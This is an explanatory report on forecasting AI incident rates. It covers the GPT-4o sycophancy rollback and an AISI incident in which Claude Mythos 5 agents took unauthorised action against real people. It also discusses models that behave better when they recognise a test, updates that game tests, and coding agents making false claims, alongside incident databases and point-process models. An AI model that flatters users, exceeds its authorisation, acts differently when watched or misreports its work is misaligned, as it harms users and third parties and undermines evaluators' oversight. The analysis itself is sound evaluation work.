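In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, made it sycophantic. The model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) that it had started training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This probably weakened another training signal that had kept flattery in check.

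OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday. Late on Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI could act much faster than Waymo because it already had a replacement that millions of people had used.

Going back to an earlier version removes whatever the update added, even if nobody yet knows the exact cause. It doesn't remove any sycophancy the earlier version already had. The next update could also cause the same problem, so OpenAI needed to change how it approved updates too. Before OpenAI released the update, some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but small trials with users looked good and the company had no specific test for sycophancy. It said it would add one.

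OpenAI could check whether the rollback worked by giving both versions of the model the same conversations and counting the sycophantic answers, but the comparison is reliable only if a model behaves in tests as it does with real users.

### Replaying a failed safety test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran into this problem after one of its tests went wrong in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with internet access and without the model's usual security filters. *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (Axios, 2026) reports that AISI was initially unsure to what extent the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario.

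AISI later replayed the scenario with several models and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Newer Claude models misbehaved less than Mythos 5, but they also more often said they were being tested. Their lower rate could therefore mean that they behave better in general or only in tests.

A model's measured failure rate can fall just because it recognises tests more often. Suppose a model misbehaves in 30% of runs when it treats the situation as real and in 10% when it treats it as a test. If the old model recognises the test in 20% of runs, its measured rate is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 30% = 26%. If a newer model recognises it in 80% of runs and is otherwise identical, its measured rate is 14%. The measured rate has nearly halved, but the rate in real use is still 30% if the model always treats real use as real.

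The replay could also understate how much the newer models have improved, because a model that thinks its targets are fictional might hold back less. AISI found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the misbehaviour. Either the belief that the target was fictional did not drive the model's behaviour, or the model did not believe what it was told.

One check is to compare old and new models only in runs where neither mentions a test. This comparison is imperfect because a model can recognise a test without saying so, and the remaining runs may differ in other ways. A more realistic scenario would help more, although AISI's original test shows the danger of using the real internet.

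The replay also leaves open whether the newer models' better behaviour is the result of a fix or of drift.

### Restoring a service without correcting the code

Companies often end an incident without correcting what caused it. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 at Microsoft, which runs OpenAI's GPT models for business customers. To study causes and remedies, the researchers selected severe incidents whose causes were documented in detail and sorted them by hand.

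Bugs in code caused 21.5% of these incidents, but changes to code made up only 7.6% of the fixes. Even if every code change was for an incident caused by a bug, engineers ended about two-thirds of the bug-related incidents without changing the code. They often preferred quick measures, such as rolling back to an earlier version, because customers were waiting.

The researchers classified how engineers ended each incident, so their results don't show that most bugs stayed in the software. Engineers may have corrected the code later, and a rollback can remove a bug that the latest release introduced. But if engineers only restart a server or send traffic elsewhere, the same bug can cause another incident. A forecaster who sees "resolved" in an incident record therefore needs to know whether a permanent repair followed.

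The number of incidents can't show whether these remedies worked. It grew nearly tenfold from the GPT-3.5 period to the period after GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, which the researchers attribute to the millions of new users.

Automated monitors also miss some incidents. People, not monitors, reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% for Microsoft's other cloud services. Users often had to report bad answers, since a model can give a useless answer while every server is running normally. If Microsoft improved its monitors, it could record more incidents even as the service became more reliable.

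### Four kinds of fix

These cases suggest four kinds of fix, which call for different forecasts. The examples in the table are changes the invoice company might make after its agent pays a fraudster.

| What the fix does | Example | What the company would see | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes a cause | It corrects code that misreads bank details | Frauds from misread details stop, and others continue | Subtract the incidents due to that cause |
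| Suppresses a symptom | It blocks large payments to new accounts | The agent keeps attempting bad payments, but the block stops them | Use the lower rate only while the block is in place |
| Moves the failure | It sends doubtful payments to a clerk, who approves some frauds | The agent makes fewer mistakes and the clerk makes more | Count failures by the agent and the clerk together |
| Changes only the measurement | It stops recording payments that it nearly sent | Recorded incidents fall, but an audit finds as many as before | Keep the old rate |

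Waymo's November update seems to have removed a cause of failures, but a later release might bring the error back, just as the August release introduced it.

OpenAI's change to GPT-4o's instructions suppressed a symptom until the company could restore the older version. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), its models reached real systems during the company's own security tests because an outside contractor's test environment was misconfigured. Correcting the setup would keep models in similar tests off the internet, but it would not change what they do when they have access.

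Some companies say that a fix is temporary. In May 2026 Waymo recalled software because its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that every affected car had received an "interim remedy". A forecaster should expect another change and re-estimate the failure rate when that change arrives.

The pause that Austin's school district demanded would have prevented Waymo's violations during the hours it covered, without making the software any better at recognising a stopped bus. But it could have led to more violations by human drivers, who also pass school buses illegally, because some passengers would have travelled with them instead. Whether children would have been safer depends on whether Waymo's cars or human drivers illegally pass school buses more often per encounter, and on how many passengers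 would have switched to a car rather than a bus or a bicycle.

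## Can public incident counts show whether AI is becoming safer?

Austin's school district could count Waymo's violations because all its buses had cameras. Most AI products have no comparable record, so researchers and journalists often turn to public databases built from news reports. Their counts are rising fast, but they can't show on their own whether AI is becoming safer, because they also rise when people use AI more or report more of its failures. Self-driving cars have some of the best figures on both harm and use. Reported crashes roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025, while crashes per mile fell by about 40%.

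### The headline counts

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harm involving AI, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of 55%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

There is no full-year figure for 2026 yet. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents that the database's editors added between May and July, which would be a pace of 592 additions a year. But at least 47 of those incidents happened before 2026, including one dated January 2020.

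Late additions also change the totals for past years, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025). At least 37 of the 148 incidents happened in 2025. If the figure of 362 counts incidents by the date they happened, additions in those three months alone raised it by about 10%. Comparisons with older years will therefore tend to understate a recent year's total.

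The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a separate incident monitor. Its monthly count reached 435 at the start of 2026 and had recently averaged more than 300, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. The AI Incident Database averaged about 30 a month in 2025. The two count roughly the same thing, so the tenfold gap suggests that both totals depend heavily on how people collect and define incidents.

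### How an incident gets into a database

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six stages an incident must pass through to be counted in a public database. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and report it. The database's editors or software then have to find the report and decide that it fits their definition. If 70% of incidents pass each stage, 12% reach the database. If 80% pass each stage, 26% do, so the count more than doubles even though the number of incidents hasn't changed.

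Some harms are far more likely than others to pass all six stages. A shocking answer from an American chatbot can go viral within hours. A credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country may never make the news, because no victim can see the pattern.

People submit reports to the AI Incident Database, and its editors check them. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, 123 named contributors had made 84% of its 5,866 submissions. Most of these contributors submitted articles they happened to read, so the incident count partly depends on what a small group of people reads.

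The count also depends on what the editors decide to look for. Atherton, one of the editors, noticed reports of AI-generated media around an election in Kosovo, then searched local news for earlier cases. At least 15 of the 148 new incidents concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The clusters could also mislead a statistician looking for reactions to incidents, because one incident can appear to cause others when it only led an editor to search for them.

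The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor uses a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then pick out incidents, as well as hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm. Articles about the same event can end up as separate events if they are published more than four days apart.

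The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* contains some odd entries. In October 2026, it listed AI's discovery of flaws in the programming language PHP as an incident on one day and as a hazard the next. It also listed a Goldman Sachs forecast of job losses as a hazard, and Ukrainian drone strikes on Russian data centres as an AI incident.

Most matches in a search on a narrow topic can be duplicates or general articles. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm, or failing to discourage it, and found 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about the problem in general, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

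Weighting incidents by severity would not easily solve these problems. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two expert reviewers rated the harm in ten incidents. Their agreement was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### One count, three factors

Apart from duplicates and false entries, the expected number of recorded incidents is:

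N = E × r × p

Here E is exposure, r is the failure rate per unit of exposure, and p is the probability that an incident is reported and reaches the database.

Earlier incidents can change all three factors. Exposure falls if a company suspends its service, as Uber did after its fatal crash. The failure rate falls if a fix works and rises if people relax. The probability of reporting rises when publicity makes people look for similar cases, as Austin's school district did after the incident in Atlanta.

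Suppose an AI product has a widely publicised failure. Its developer fixes the cause, journalists start covering the problem, and the product keeps gaining users:

| | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 10 million uses | 15 million uses |
| Failure rate | 10 per million uses | 5 per million uses |
| Probability of reporting | 20% | 60% |
| Recorded incidents | 20 | 45 |

A product can become twice as safe per use while the number of recorded incidents more than doubles. The count can also stay low while the failure rate rises, if journalists lose interest during a quiet period as precautions weaken.

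The same arithmetic applies to the 55% rise in the AI Incident Database's incident count. If use of AI doubled and reporting did not change, the failure rate fell by 22%. If use grew by 20% and the probability of reporting by 30%, the failure rate barely changed. TIME attributes part of the rise to increased media attention, but nobody has measured how much.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals because a constant bias cancels out when we compare two periods. This works if journalists miss 80% of incidents in both years, but not if an incident in the first year makes them more attentive in the second. Trends can therefore mislead us after an incident, when we would most want to know whether a fix worked.

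### News reports and mandatory reports of self-driving crashes

California's records on self-driving cars offer a rare way to check news-based incident counts. Companies that test the cars there must report each collision within ten days and their mileage every year. In April 2026, Abraham and colleagues compared the collision reports with the AI Incident Database's 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025.

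The two monthly series were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.123 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). News can lag behind events, so the researchers also shifted one series by up to six months in either direction. The strongest correlation, with the news series two months behind, was 0.199, which was still not statistically significant.

They then sorted the months in each series into six phases, such as "rapid expansion" and "endemic and mitigated", by how high the count was and whether it was rising. The two series were in the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

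Some of this disagreement was inevitable. The database had no incidents in 54% of the months compared, while California's reports had no month in the no-incident phase, so the phases could have matched in at most 46% of months. Small counts also weaken a correlation. If journalists covered a fixed share of crashes, yielding an average of 0.8 incidents a month, and the true monthly level typically varied by half its average, the correlation would be only about 0.4, because most of the variation in the counts would be due to chance.

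The comparison is therefore good evidence that the database can't track self-driving crashes from month to month, but weaker evidence about changes over several years. The paper dates the comparison from January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months, but gives results for 85 months.

The researchers used mileage figures to estimate an incident rate for self-driving cars from December 2020 to November 2024. The database had 39 incidents in that period, and the cars drove 23.4 million miles in California, which gives 1.67 incidents per million miles. The monthly rate fell by an average of 0.023 incidents per million miles each month, or about 1.1 over the four years.

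This would be a large improvement, but it is not statistically significant (p = 0.274). If the true rate had been stable, a trend at least this steep, up or down, would occur 27% of the time. The rate is also imprecise because it includes some incidents from outside California but only miles driven in California. As companies expanded to other states, this mismatch would have made their cars look more dangerous.

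Even the direction of the trend in the raw count depends on which date the researchers used for each incident. Over the full period, the count rose by about 44% every 37 months when they used the date the incident happened, but fell when they used the date it was reported.

### Did self-driving cars go through crisis and recovery?

Abraham and colleagues describe a cycle in the news-based series. Incidents rose sharply and then returned to normal after a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, a fatal Uber crash in 2018 and a 2023 accident in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. They say the first two recoveries took 6 to 12 months and attribute them to pressure from regulators, courts and the public. If they are right, this would be direct evidence that an AI failure rate depends on past failures.

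The paper's own tests do not support the cycle of reaction and relaxation. The researchers compared the number of incidents in the six months before and after 17 events, including crashes, new rules and company decisions, and found no significant change after any of them. The number was higher after the Tesla crash but lower after the Uber crash. It also rose after four of the eight events that they expected to reduce incidents.

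One suggested explanation is that companies responded so quickly that the six months after a crash included both the crisis and the recovery. That is possible, but then no one could distinguish the cycle from no effect using these data.

A stable incident rate fits the monthly counts well. If 75 incidents were spread over 128 months at random, we would expect about 71 months to have none, and 73 did. Regression to the mean would also make an unusually bad month look like a crisis followed by a recovery. The chart may also exaggerate the cycle because it combines the phases of the previous 12 months, so a single bad month stays in it for a year and then disappears.

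There is no mileage data before December 2020, so this study cannot show whether the rate per mile changed after the 2016 and 2018 crashes. According to the paper, exposure dominates the series and the data do not clearly show the later phases.

There is better evidence from Cruise's suspension of its driverless service in October 2023. Cruise had been filing six to eight mandatory collision reports a month, and after the suspension it filed almost none. The count of incidents based on news reports rose slightly over the same months, as journalists covered the story. An analyst who saw only the news reports could have concluded that the suspension had failed.

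Cruise's suspension was clearly a reaction to an incident, but it reduced crashes by reducing exposure, because the cars had stopped driving. The drop in crashes doesn't show that the cars would have been safer per mile if they had continued.

### Deepfakes, where nobody could recall the product

If companies' responses caused the cycle in self-driving cars, we would expect no recovery for a technology that no company controls. Abraham and colleagues tested this with 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025.

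Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so the researchers estimated exposure from the popularity of eight free deepfake programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They counted the stars users had given each program and halved a star's weight every two years, since old programs fall out of use. They also adjusted for Google searches for "deepfake".

The adjusted series jumped in March 2022 and on average stayed high for the remaining 43 months. The raw count did not rise sharply until 2023. The researchers say the change is irreversible because there is no way to recall the programs.

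The change looks less permanent when the same data are divided into shorter periods. From February to September 2025, the raw count was at its highest, at 13.2 incidents a month, but the adjusted series was back near its long-run average. The researchers leave open whether deepfakes had become less harmful per use or GitHub stars had grown faster than use.

Stars are a weak measure of use because people can star a program they never run, and a criminal gang may make thousands of deepfakes without starring the program it uses. Media attention is another problem, since interest in generative AI surged in 2023. The researchers acknowledge that no adjustment can fully separate a rise in deepfakes from a rise in people looking for them.

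The study also reports that one intervention worked. After TikTok tightened its policy in August 2020, the adjusted series fell significantly. However, the comparison covered only three months on each side, when the database had 0.2 to 0.3 deepfake incidents a month. At that rate, each three-month window would contain about one incident, so the result may depend on one or two cases.

Social media companies may have removed more deepfakes while even more people made them, so the high count doesn't show that nobody reacted. Still, a forecaster shouldn't assume that deepfake incidents will fall after a scandal, because the people who make the tools are mostly not the people who could respond.

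### Separating use from harm per use

Mengesha and colleagues, in a companion project to the Abraham study, propose estimating exposure and harm separately before drawing conclusions. An analyst first writes a precise question that names who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm counts and over what period. The analyst then estimates total harm (H) and exposure (E) in two periods and calculates the change in harm per use:

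change in harm per use = (H₂/H₁) ÷ (E₂/E₁)

The result falls into one of four categories:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per use rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per use falling | Mitigating | Receding |

If the evidence is too weak to tell whether either trend is up or down, the question is unclassifiable. The analyst gives a range for each estimate to reflect uncertainty. A computer then draws many values from those ranges and calculates a probability for each category.

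For self-driving cars, the researchers used crashes reported to the US regulator, NHTSA, instead of news reports. There were 537 crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, mostly involving property damage. Estimated mileage grew much faster, from about 57 million miles to 187 million. Crashes per million miles therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.4, and the method gives a 91% probability of "mitigating".

The mileage for 2025 is a rough extrapolation, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. The rate would have stayed the same only if the cars had driven about 108 million miles that year. The researchers estimate that Waymo's cars alone drove about 70 million miles between July and December.

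The cause of the fall is less clear. Like the fall in disengagements at Cruise and Pony AI, this one could come from drift or from a reaction to past failures. Waymo's school-bus fix can't explain it, because the company reported no collisions from the failures that the fix corrected.

The researchers' main example, chatbots and self-harm, rests on weaker data. They estimated that US users had about 4 million conversations about suicide or self-harm in 2024, and that chatbots responded harmfully in 2.4 million of them. For 2025, the estimates were 12 million conversations and 4 million harmful responses. The number of harmful responses rose, but their share fell from 60% to about a third. The method gives a 59% probability of "mitigating", 32% of "unclassifiable" and 10% of "escalating".

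That improvement comes almost entirely from tests by OpenAI. The researchers took the share of bad responses in the company's tests of difficult conversations and applied it to real conversations with all the main chatbots. If models behave better in tests than with distressed users, or if other companies' chatbots improved less, the true improvement was smaller. Incident reports contributed little to the estimate. The AI Incident Database had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the estimated number of harmful conversations they represented rose from 2 to at least 10,014, mostly because two entries each covered a large group of users.

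Deliberate misuse is harder to classify because attackers don't report failed attempts. The FBI received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025, but nobody knows how many people saw a deepfake scam and ignored it. Mengesha and colleagues therefore left deepfake investment scams unclassified. Their caution is another reason to doubt conclusions based on GitHub stars.

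The method also can't detect the kind of reaction Abraham and colleagues looked for. It compares totals for two periods, so a failure rate that doubled in spring and recovered by autumn could look the same as one that stayed constant. An analyst would need monthly figures for both harm and use to see a reaction.

### Incidents as a share of AI news

The OECD adjusts for the growth of AI in another way, by measuring incidents as a share of all AI-related events its system detects. In *AI incidents analysis and trends*, a January 2026 talk, its researchers reported that the number of incidents was rising but the share was stable. According to the OECD monitor's website, the share had fallen by October 2026.

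Those events are groups of news articles that mention AI, so the share shows how much of AI news is about harm. This makes it a useful check on the incident count. If newspapers publish twice as many AI stories of every kind, the incident count will double, but the share will correctly stay the same.

The number of AI news events doesn't measure how much people use AI. Suppose incidents rise from 300 to 450 a month while AI news events rise from 10,000 to 15,000. Incidents are 3% of news events in both periods. Assuming the fraction of incidents reported stays the same, incidents per use halve if AI use triples, but rise by 25% if it grows by only 20%.

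The share can also change for reasons unrelated to safety. A wave of product launches or stock market stories would lower it. After a serious failure, hearings, lawsuits and new rules would add AI news events without necessarily adding incidents, so the share could fall even if nothing had been fixed.

A stable total can also hide changes in particular harms. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper, sorts the reports into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share of coverage, some come and go, and others decline. Because these are shares, a theme can decline when journalists write more about another one. The share for privacy, for example, could fall even if the number of privacy incidents rose.

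## Which mathematical models let a failure rate depend on its past?

Even with monthly figures for harm and use, which public databases lack, an analyst making a forecast must decide how one incident affects the chance of the next. Statisticians have several models for this, most of them developed for machines, software and earthquakes. Some predict a lower failure rate after an incident, some a higher one, and some no change. Most incident records are too short to show which model is right, so the choice depends heavily on what else the analyst knows about the system.

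### From intensity to forecast

Each model is a formula for the intensity, λ(t), which is the failure rate given everything that has happened so far. The expected number of events in a very short time dt is λ(t)dt (Rasmussen, 2018, *Lecture Notes*). If the intensity is 0.1 a month, the chance of an incident in the next three days is about 1%.

The intensity λ can change over a longer period, so the analyst integrates it. The chance of no incident between now and time t is exp(−∫λ(s)ds), with the integral running from now to t. If λ is constant, this is the Poisson formula behind the constant-rate forecast. The same formulas work if t counts units of use, such as invoices handled, instead of months.

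### Reliability growth

In 1964 J. T. Duane, an engineer at General Electric, noticed that the total number of failures in several kinds of machine grew as a power of operating time. Larry Crow later turned this pattern into a statistical model. The expected number of failures by time t is at^β, so the intensity is:

λ(t) = aβt^(β−1)

Failures become rarer if β is below 1 and more common if it is above 1. Suppose the invoice agent had ten incidents in its first million invoices and β is 0.5. The expected total reaches 20 by the four-millionth invoice, an average of 5 per million, but the intensity at that point is 2.5 per million. A constant-rate forecast based on the whole record would therefore be twice the current intensity.

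Goel and Okumoto proposed a model for software in 1979. It starts with a limited number of faults, a on average, and users run into each of them at rate b:

λ(t) = abe^(−bt)

With 20 faults and b = 0.1 a month, the rate falls from 2 failures a month at release to 0.6 a year later. The expected total cannot exceed 20, whereas the total in Duane and Crow's model grows without limit. The total can pass 20 if updates add new faults, as Waymo's August 2025 release did.

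In both models the failure rate depends on time or use but not on past incidents, so a failure today doesn't change tomorrow's rate. They describe gradual change and can still fit well when engineers improve a system steadily. Pan and colleagues cite a car-by-car analysis of California's self-driving disengagements that compared four models of this kind and found improvement at some manufacturers.

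### Repairs and self-updates

Brown and Proschan's model of imperfect repair, from 1983, adds what happens after each failure. With probability p, the repair makes the system as good as new. Otherwise the system works again but is in the same condition as just before it failed. The intensity is:

λ(t) = r(t − t₀)

Here t₀ is the time of the last complete repair, and r(x) is the failure rate of a system x months after it was new. Suppose r(x) is 0.02x a month, so the rate after ten months is 0.2. If the system then fails and p is 0.3, the rate after the repair has a 30% chance of being zero and a 70% chance of still being 0.2. It averages 0.14 and then rises again.

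Software does not wear out as a pump does, but the precautions around it can weaken over time. Restarting a server without correcting the code is an example of the second kind of repair. The model does not allow for repairs that make the system worse, which is a serious omission for software.

Pan and colleagues would treat every update that an AI system makes to itself and keeps as a repair that needs requalification, because an update can damage earlier abilities or raise a test score by exploiting a weakness in the test. Engineers would give each update a version number, have it tested independently, and compare failures before and after it. A person would confirm any important change.

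Comparing versions by their failures in real use would be slow. If an update halved the invoice agent's failure rate from four per million to two, the company would need about 11 million invoices on each version for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. At 2 million invoices a year, that would take more than five years per version. A system that updated itself monthly would process only about 170,000 invoices on each version, with an average of less than one incident. Requalification would therefore have to rely mainly on tests.

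### When an incident lowers the rate

Isham and Westcott (1979), in *A self-correcting point process*, studied events whose number stays close to a fixed schedule. The rate rises when there have been fewer events than the schedule implies and falls when there have been more. One version is:

λ(t) = exp(a + bt − cN(t))

N(t) is the number of past incidents, a sets the starting level, b is how fast quiet time raises the rate, and c is how strongly each incident lowers it. Rasmussen explains that the formula uses an exponential because subtracting a fixed amount after every incident could make the rate negative. With the exponential, each incident multiplies the rate by e^(−c), which is always positive, so the rate stays positive.

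Suppose the logarithm of the failure rate rises by b = 0.06 a month and falls by c = 0.6 at each incident. An incident then cuts the rate by 45%, since e^(−0.6) is about 0.55, and the rate returns to its earlier level after ten quiet months. If the rate was 0.1 a month just before an incident, the chance of another within three months is about 16%, compared with 26% under a constant rate of 0.1 a month.

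The long-run average is b/c, or 0.1 incidents a month. When incidents come faster than that, cN(t) grows faster than bt and the rate falls, and when they come more slowly, the rate rises. The starting level, a, doesn't affect this average. A system that starts with twice the incident rate has about 1.2 more incidents in total (ln 2 ÷ 0.6), however long it runs.

This is close to Wilde's theory that drivers always return to the same level of risk. If engineers halved the invoice agent's failure rate once, the company would avoid about one incident and then relax its precautions until the rate returned to its earlier level. To lower the average permanently, the company would have to relax more slowly or react more strongly to each incident. For example, regular audits that halved b, the rate at which precautions relax, would halve the long-run failure rate.

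Isham and Westcott also proved that the variance of the count stays bounded as time passes. At a constant rate of 0.1 a month, the number of incidents in ten years averages 12 and usually falls between 6 and 19. In the self-correcting example, which starts from the same rate, the number would almost always fall between 10 and 14.

Few incident records are likely to be as regular as self-correction would make them. In Pan and colleagues' analysis, monthly disengagements varied more than a Poisson model predicts at all four self-driving companies, and at Pony AI the variance was three times the predicted value. This is only weak evidence against self-correction, because a reaction that takes years would barely affect month-to-month variation.

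Earthquake research gives a reason not to trust a model just because its mechanism sounds right. The seismic gap hypothesis holds that the same stretch of a fault breaks at roughly regular intervals, so a stretch that has been quiet for a long time is due for a large earthquake. *Including stress relaxation in point-process model for seismic occurrence* (2023) reports that the hypothesis did poorly in tests, although some forecasters still use it.

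The formula also sets no upper limit on the failure rate. In the example, the rate after five quiet years would be 37 times as high as at the start. A company's rate should instead level off once it has completely forgotten its last incident.

### A reaction that fades completely

The pattern that Madsen found in coal mines has such a ceiling. Consider a system that would fail once a year if nothing had prompted anyone to be careful. After a failure, the rate is 85% lower for two years. It then rises in a straight line, which is an assumption, and is back to normal five years after the failure. If u is the number of years since the last failure, the intensity is:

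- 0.15 a year when u is below 2
- 0.15 + 0.85(u − 2)/3 when u is between 2 and 5
- 1 a year when u is above 5

Each failure restarts the pattern. The average gap between failures is the area under the curve showing the chance that a gap lasts at least u years. The first two years contribute 1.73 years to this area, the next three contribute 1.30, and all later years contribute 0.13. The average gap is therefore about 3.2 years, and the long-run rate is about 0.32 failures a year.

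An analyst with a very long record would estimate 0.32 correctly and still make poor forecasts:

| Years since the last failure | True rate per year | True chance of a failure in the next year | Constant-rate forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 14% | 27% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 25% | 27% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 44% | 27% |
| 4 | 0.72 | 58% | 27% |
| 5 or more | 1.00 | 63% | 27% |

The constant rate is twice the true rate just after a failure and a third of it after five years without one. The error is largest when the record looks best, although only 13% of gaps between failures last at least five years.

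These errors depend on the reaction being as strong as Madsen estimated. Suppose instead that a failure lowers the rate by 14%, and only in the second year after it, as Gowrisankaran and colleagues found for less severe mining accidents. The long-run rate would then be 0.97 a year, and the constant-rate estimate would never be more than about 12% from the true rate, so an analyst who ignored the reaction would lose little accuracy.

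### When an incident raises the rate

A self-exciting process, or Hawkes process, makes the opposite prediction. In its simplest form the intensity is:

λ(t) = μ + α Σ e^(−β(t − tᵢ))

The background rate is μ, and the sum covers all past incidents, which happened at times tᵢ. Each incident raises the rate by α, and the increase fades at speed β. *A Review of Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Point Processes and Their Applications* (Reinhart, 2017) lists earthquakes, infectious disease and crime among the uses of such models. Rasmussen describes a version in which larger earthquakes raise the rate more, and an analyst could treat severe AI incidents the same way.

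The ratio α/β is the average number of further incidents that each incident directly causes. If the ratio is 0.25, the long-run rate is μ/(1 − 0.25), a third above the background rate μ. If it reaches 1, each incident causes at least one more on average, and the expected rate grows without limit.

Road accidents are a mild example, because one crash can cause a pile-up or a traffic jam that other drivers run into. Göttlich and Schillinger (2024), in *Data-inspired modeling of accidents in traffic flow networks using the Hawkes process*, cite earlier estimates that 6 to 10% of accidents arise this way. There would then be 6 to 11% more accidents than the background rate alone would produce.

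One study examined about 30,000 road accidents in part of southern England in 2018. Gaps of up to six minutes between accidents were more common than they would be if accidents happened independently at a constant rate, and gaps of around 20 minutes were less common. But rush hours also bring accidents closer together, even if no accident causes another, so the excess of short gaps is consistent with self-excitation but is not good evidence for it.

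### Do an AI agent's errors cause more errors?

*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* fits a self-exciting model to 161 errors that AI coding agents made in 163 sessions from five software projects. In 111 of them the agent made a false claim about its project or environment, and in the other 50 it took an invalid action. In one session the agent looked for a script in the wrong place, then three minutes later reported that a piece of setup was missing, although it had already seen that piece.

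In the model, the effect of each error fades over 0.8 to 3.2 minutes and does not carry over between sessions. The researchers fitted the model to the earlier sessions and tested it on 78 later ones, which contained 52 errors. They compared it with a model that used the same background information but not past errors.

The self-exciting model predicted the timing of 52 errors better by 10.0 nats (units of natural log probability), with a 90% interval from 3.0 to 17.6. It gave the observed timing a probability about 22,000 times as high, which is an average of about 21% higher per error. But only 23 of the errors followed an earlier one in the same session. In a previous test with 20 errors, the gain was 1.9 nats, and its 95% interval included zero.

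The study counts idle time, which could explain part of the gain. Sessions average six days, and an agent that works in short bursts can make errors only during those bursts, so its errors will be close together even if none causes another. The comparison model accounts for the age of the session, but not for each burst of work.

A separate analysis avoids this problem by counting the agent's decisions instead of minutes. Of the 9,017 decisions in 950 runs of a safety benchmark, 270 failed for technical reasons, such as a command with a missing part. Including past failures again improved the predictions, by 4.2 nats per 1,000 decisions. Here the main alternative explanation is a persistent fault, such as a program missing from the test computer, which makes every attempt to use it fail.

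Experiments are better evidence that errors cause further errors. The paper cites one in which researchers inserted mistakes into the text a model was working from, and the model then did worse on later steps. This happened with models of different sizes but not with the tested versions that reasoned before answering, so self-excitation may be weaker in agents built on reasoning models.

In the version of the model fitted to coding sessions, past errors can raise the error rate but never lower it below the background rate. The fit therefore could not have shown self-correction, even if agents did become more careful after a mistake.

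The researchers also trained a simulated supervisor on a self-exciting process. During quiet spells, it checked less and became readier to hand control back to the AI. That is sensible if the danger from an error fades with time, but not if quiet periods make failures more likely. The supervisor's behavior also depended on the strength of the self-excitation. When the simulation began under AI control, the supervisor kept a human in charge 1% of the time with half the standard self-excitation and 74% of the time with one and a half times the standard.

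### Clusters within sessions, fixes across months

An AI product can be self-exciting over minutes and self-correcting over months. A wrong claim stays in the agent's working text and misleads it until the session ends. Meanwhile the developer reads reports of failed sessions and improves the next release. For a session in month k, the intensity at minute s could be:

λ(s) = Bₖ + α Σ e^(−β(s − sᵢ))

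The sum covers only earlier errors in the same session, at minutes sᵢ, and Bₖ is the background rate that month. Suppose B starts at 0.01 errors a minute, α is 0.125 and β is 0.5. Each error then causes 0.25 more on average, and an hour-long session has about 0.8 errors. If fixes lower B by 10% a month, an hour-long session a year later has about 0.23.

The remaining errors look more clustered. The error rate just after an error rises from about 13 times the background rate in the first month to about 45 times a year later, because the background rate has fallen while the effect of an error has not. So someone supervising a single session should still step in after an error, but an insurer covering thousands of sessions should lower its forecast for the year.

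If errors are common in the early months and rare in the later ones, an analyst who fits one self-exciting model to the whole year might wrongly conclude that the effects of each error last for weeks. Separate terms for sessions and months avoid this mistake.

Engineers have used similar combinations for physical networks. *Reactive point processes* (2015) models fires, explosions and power failures in New York City's underground electrical grid. The rate rises after a failure and falls after an inspection or repair. Because the model includes inspections, the researchers could simulate different inspection policies.

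*An Ephemerally Self-Exciting Point Process* (2018) gives the example of a broken pipe that raises the failure rate of the rest of the network only until somebody repairs it. For a coding agent, starting a new session or deleting a false claim from its working text could have the same effect as the repair.

### Switching between hidden states

A company may also alternate between careful and careless periods that outsiders can't observe. The intensity is then:

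λ(t) = λ_S(t)

In one kind of model, a company switches between states that each have their own failure rate, and the forecaster infers the current state from past incidents. Suppose the rate is 0.05 incidents a month when the company is careful and 0.25 when it is careless, and that both states are equally likely at first. The forecast is then 0.15 incidents a month. An incident is five times as likely in the careless state, so if one occurs, the chance that the company is careless rises from 50% to 83%, and the forecast rises to 0.22. If six months pass without an incident instead, the forecast falls to about 0.10, assuming the company doesn't switch states during that time.

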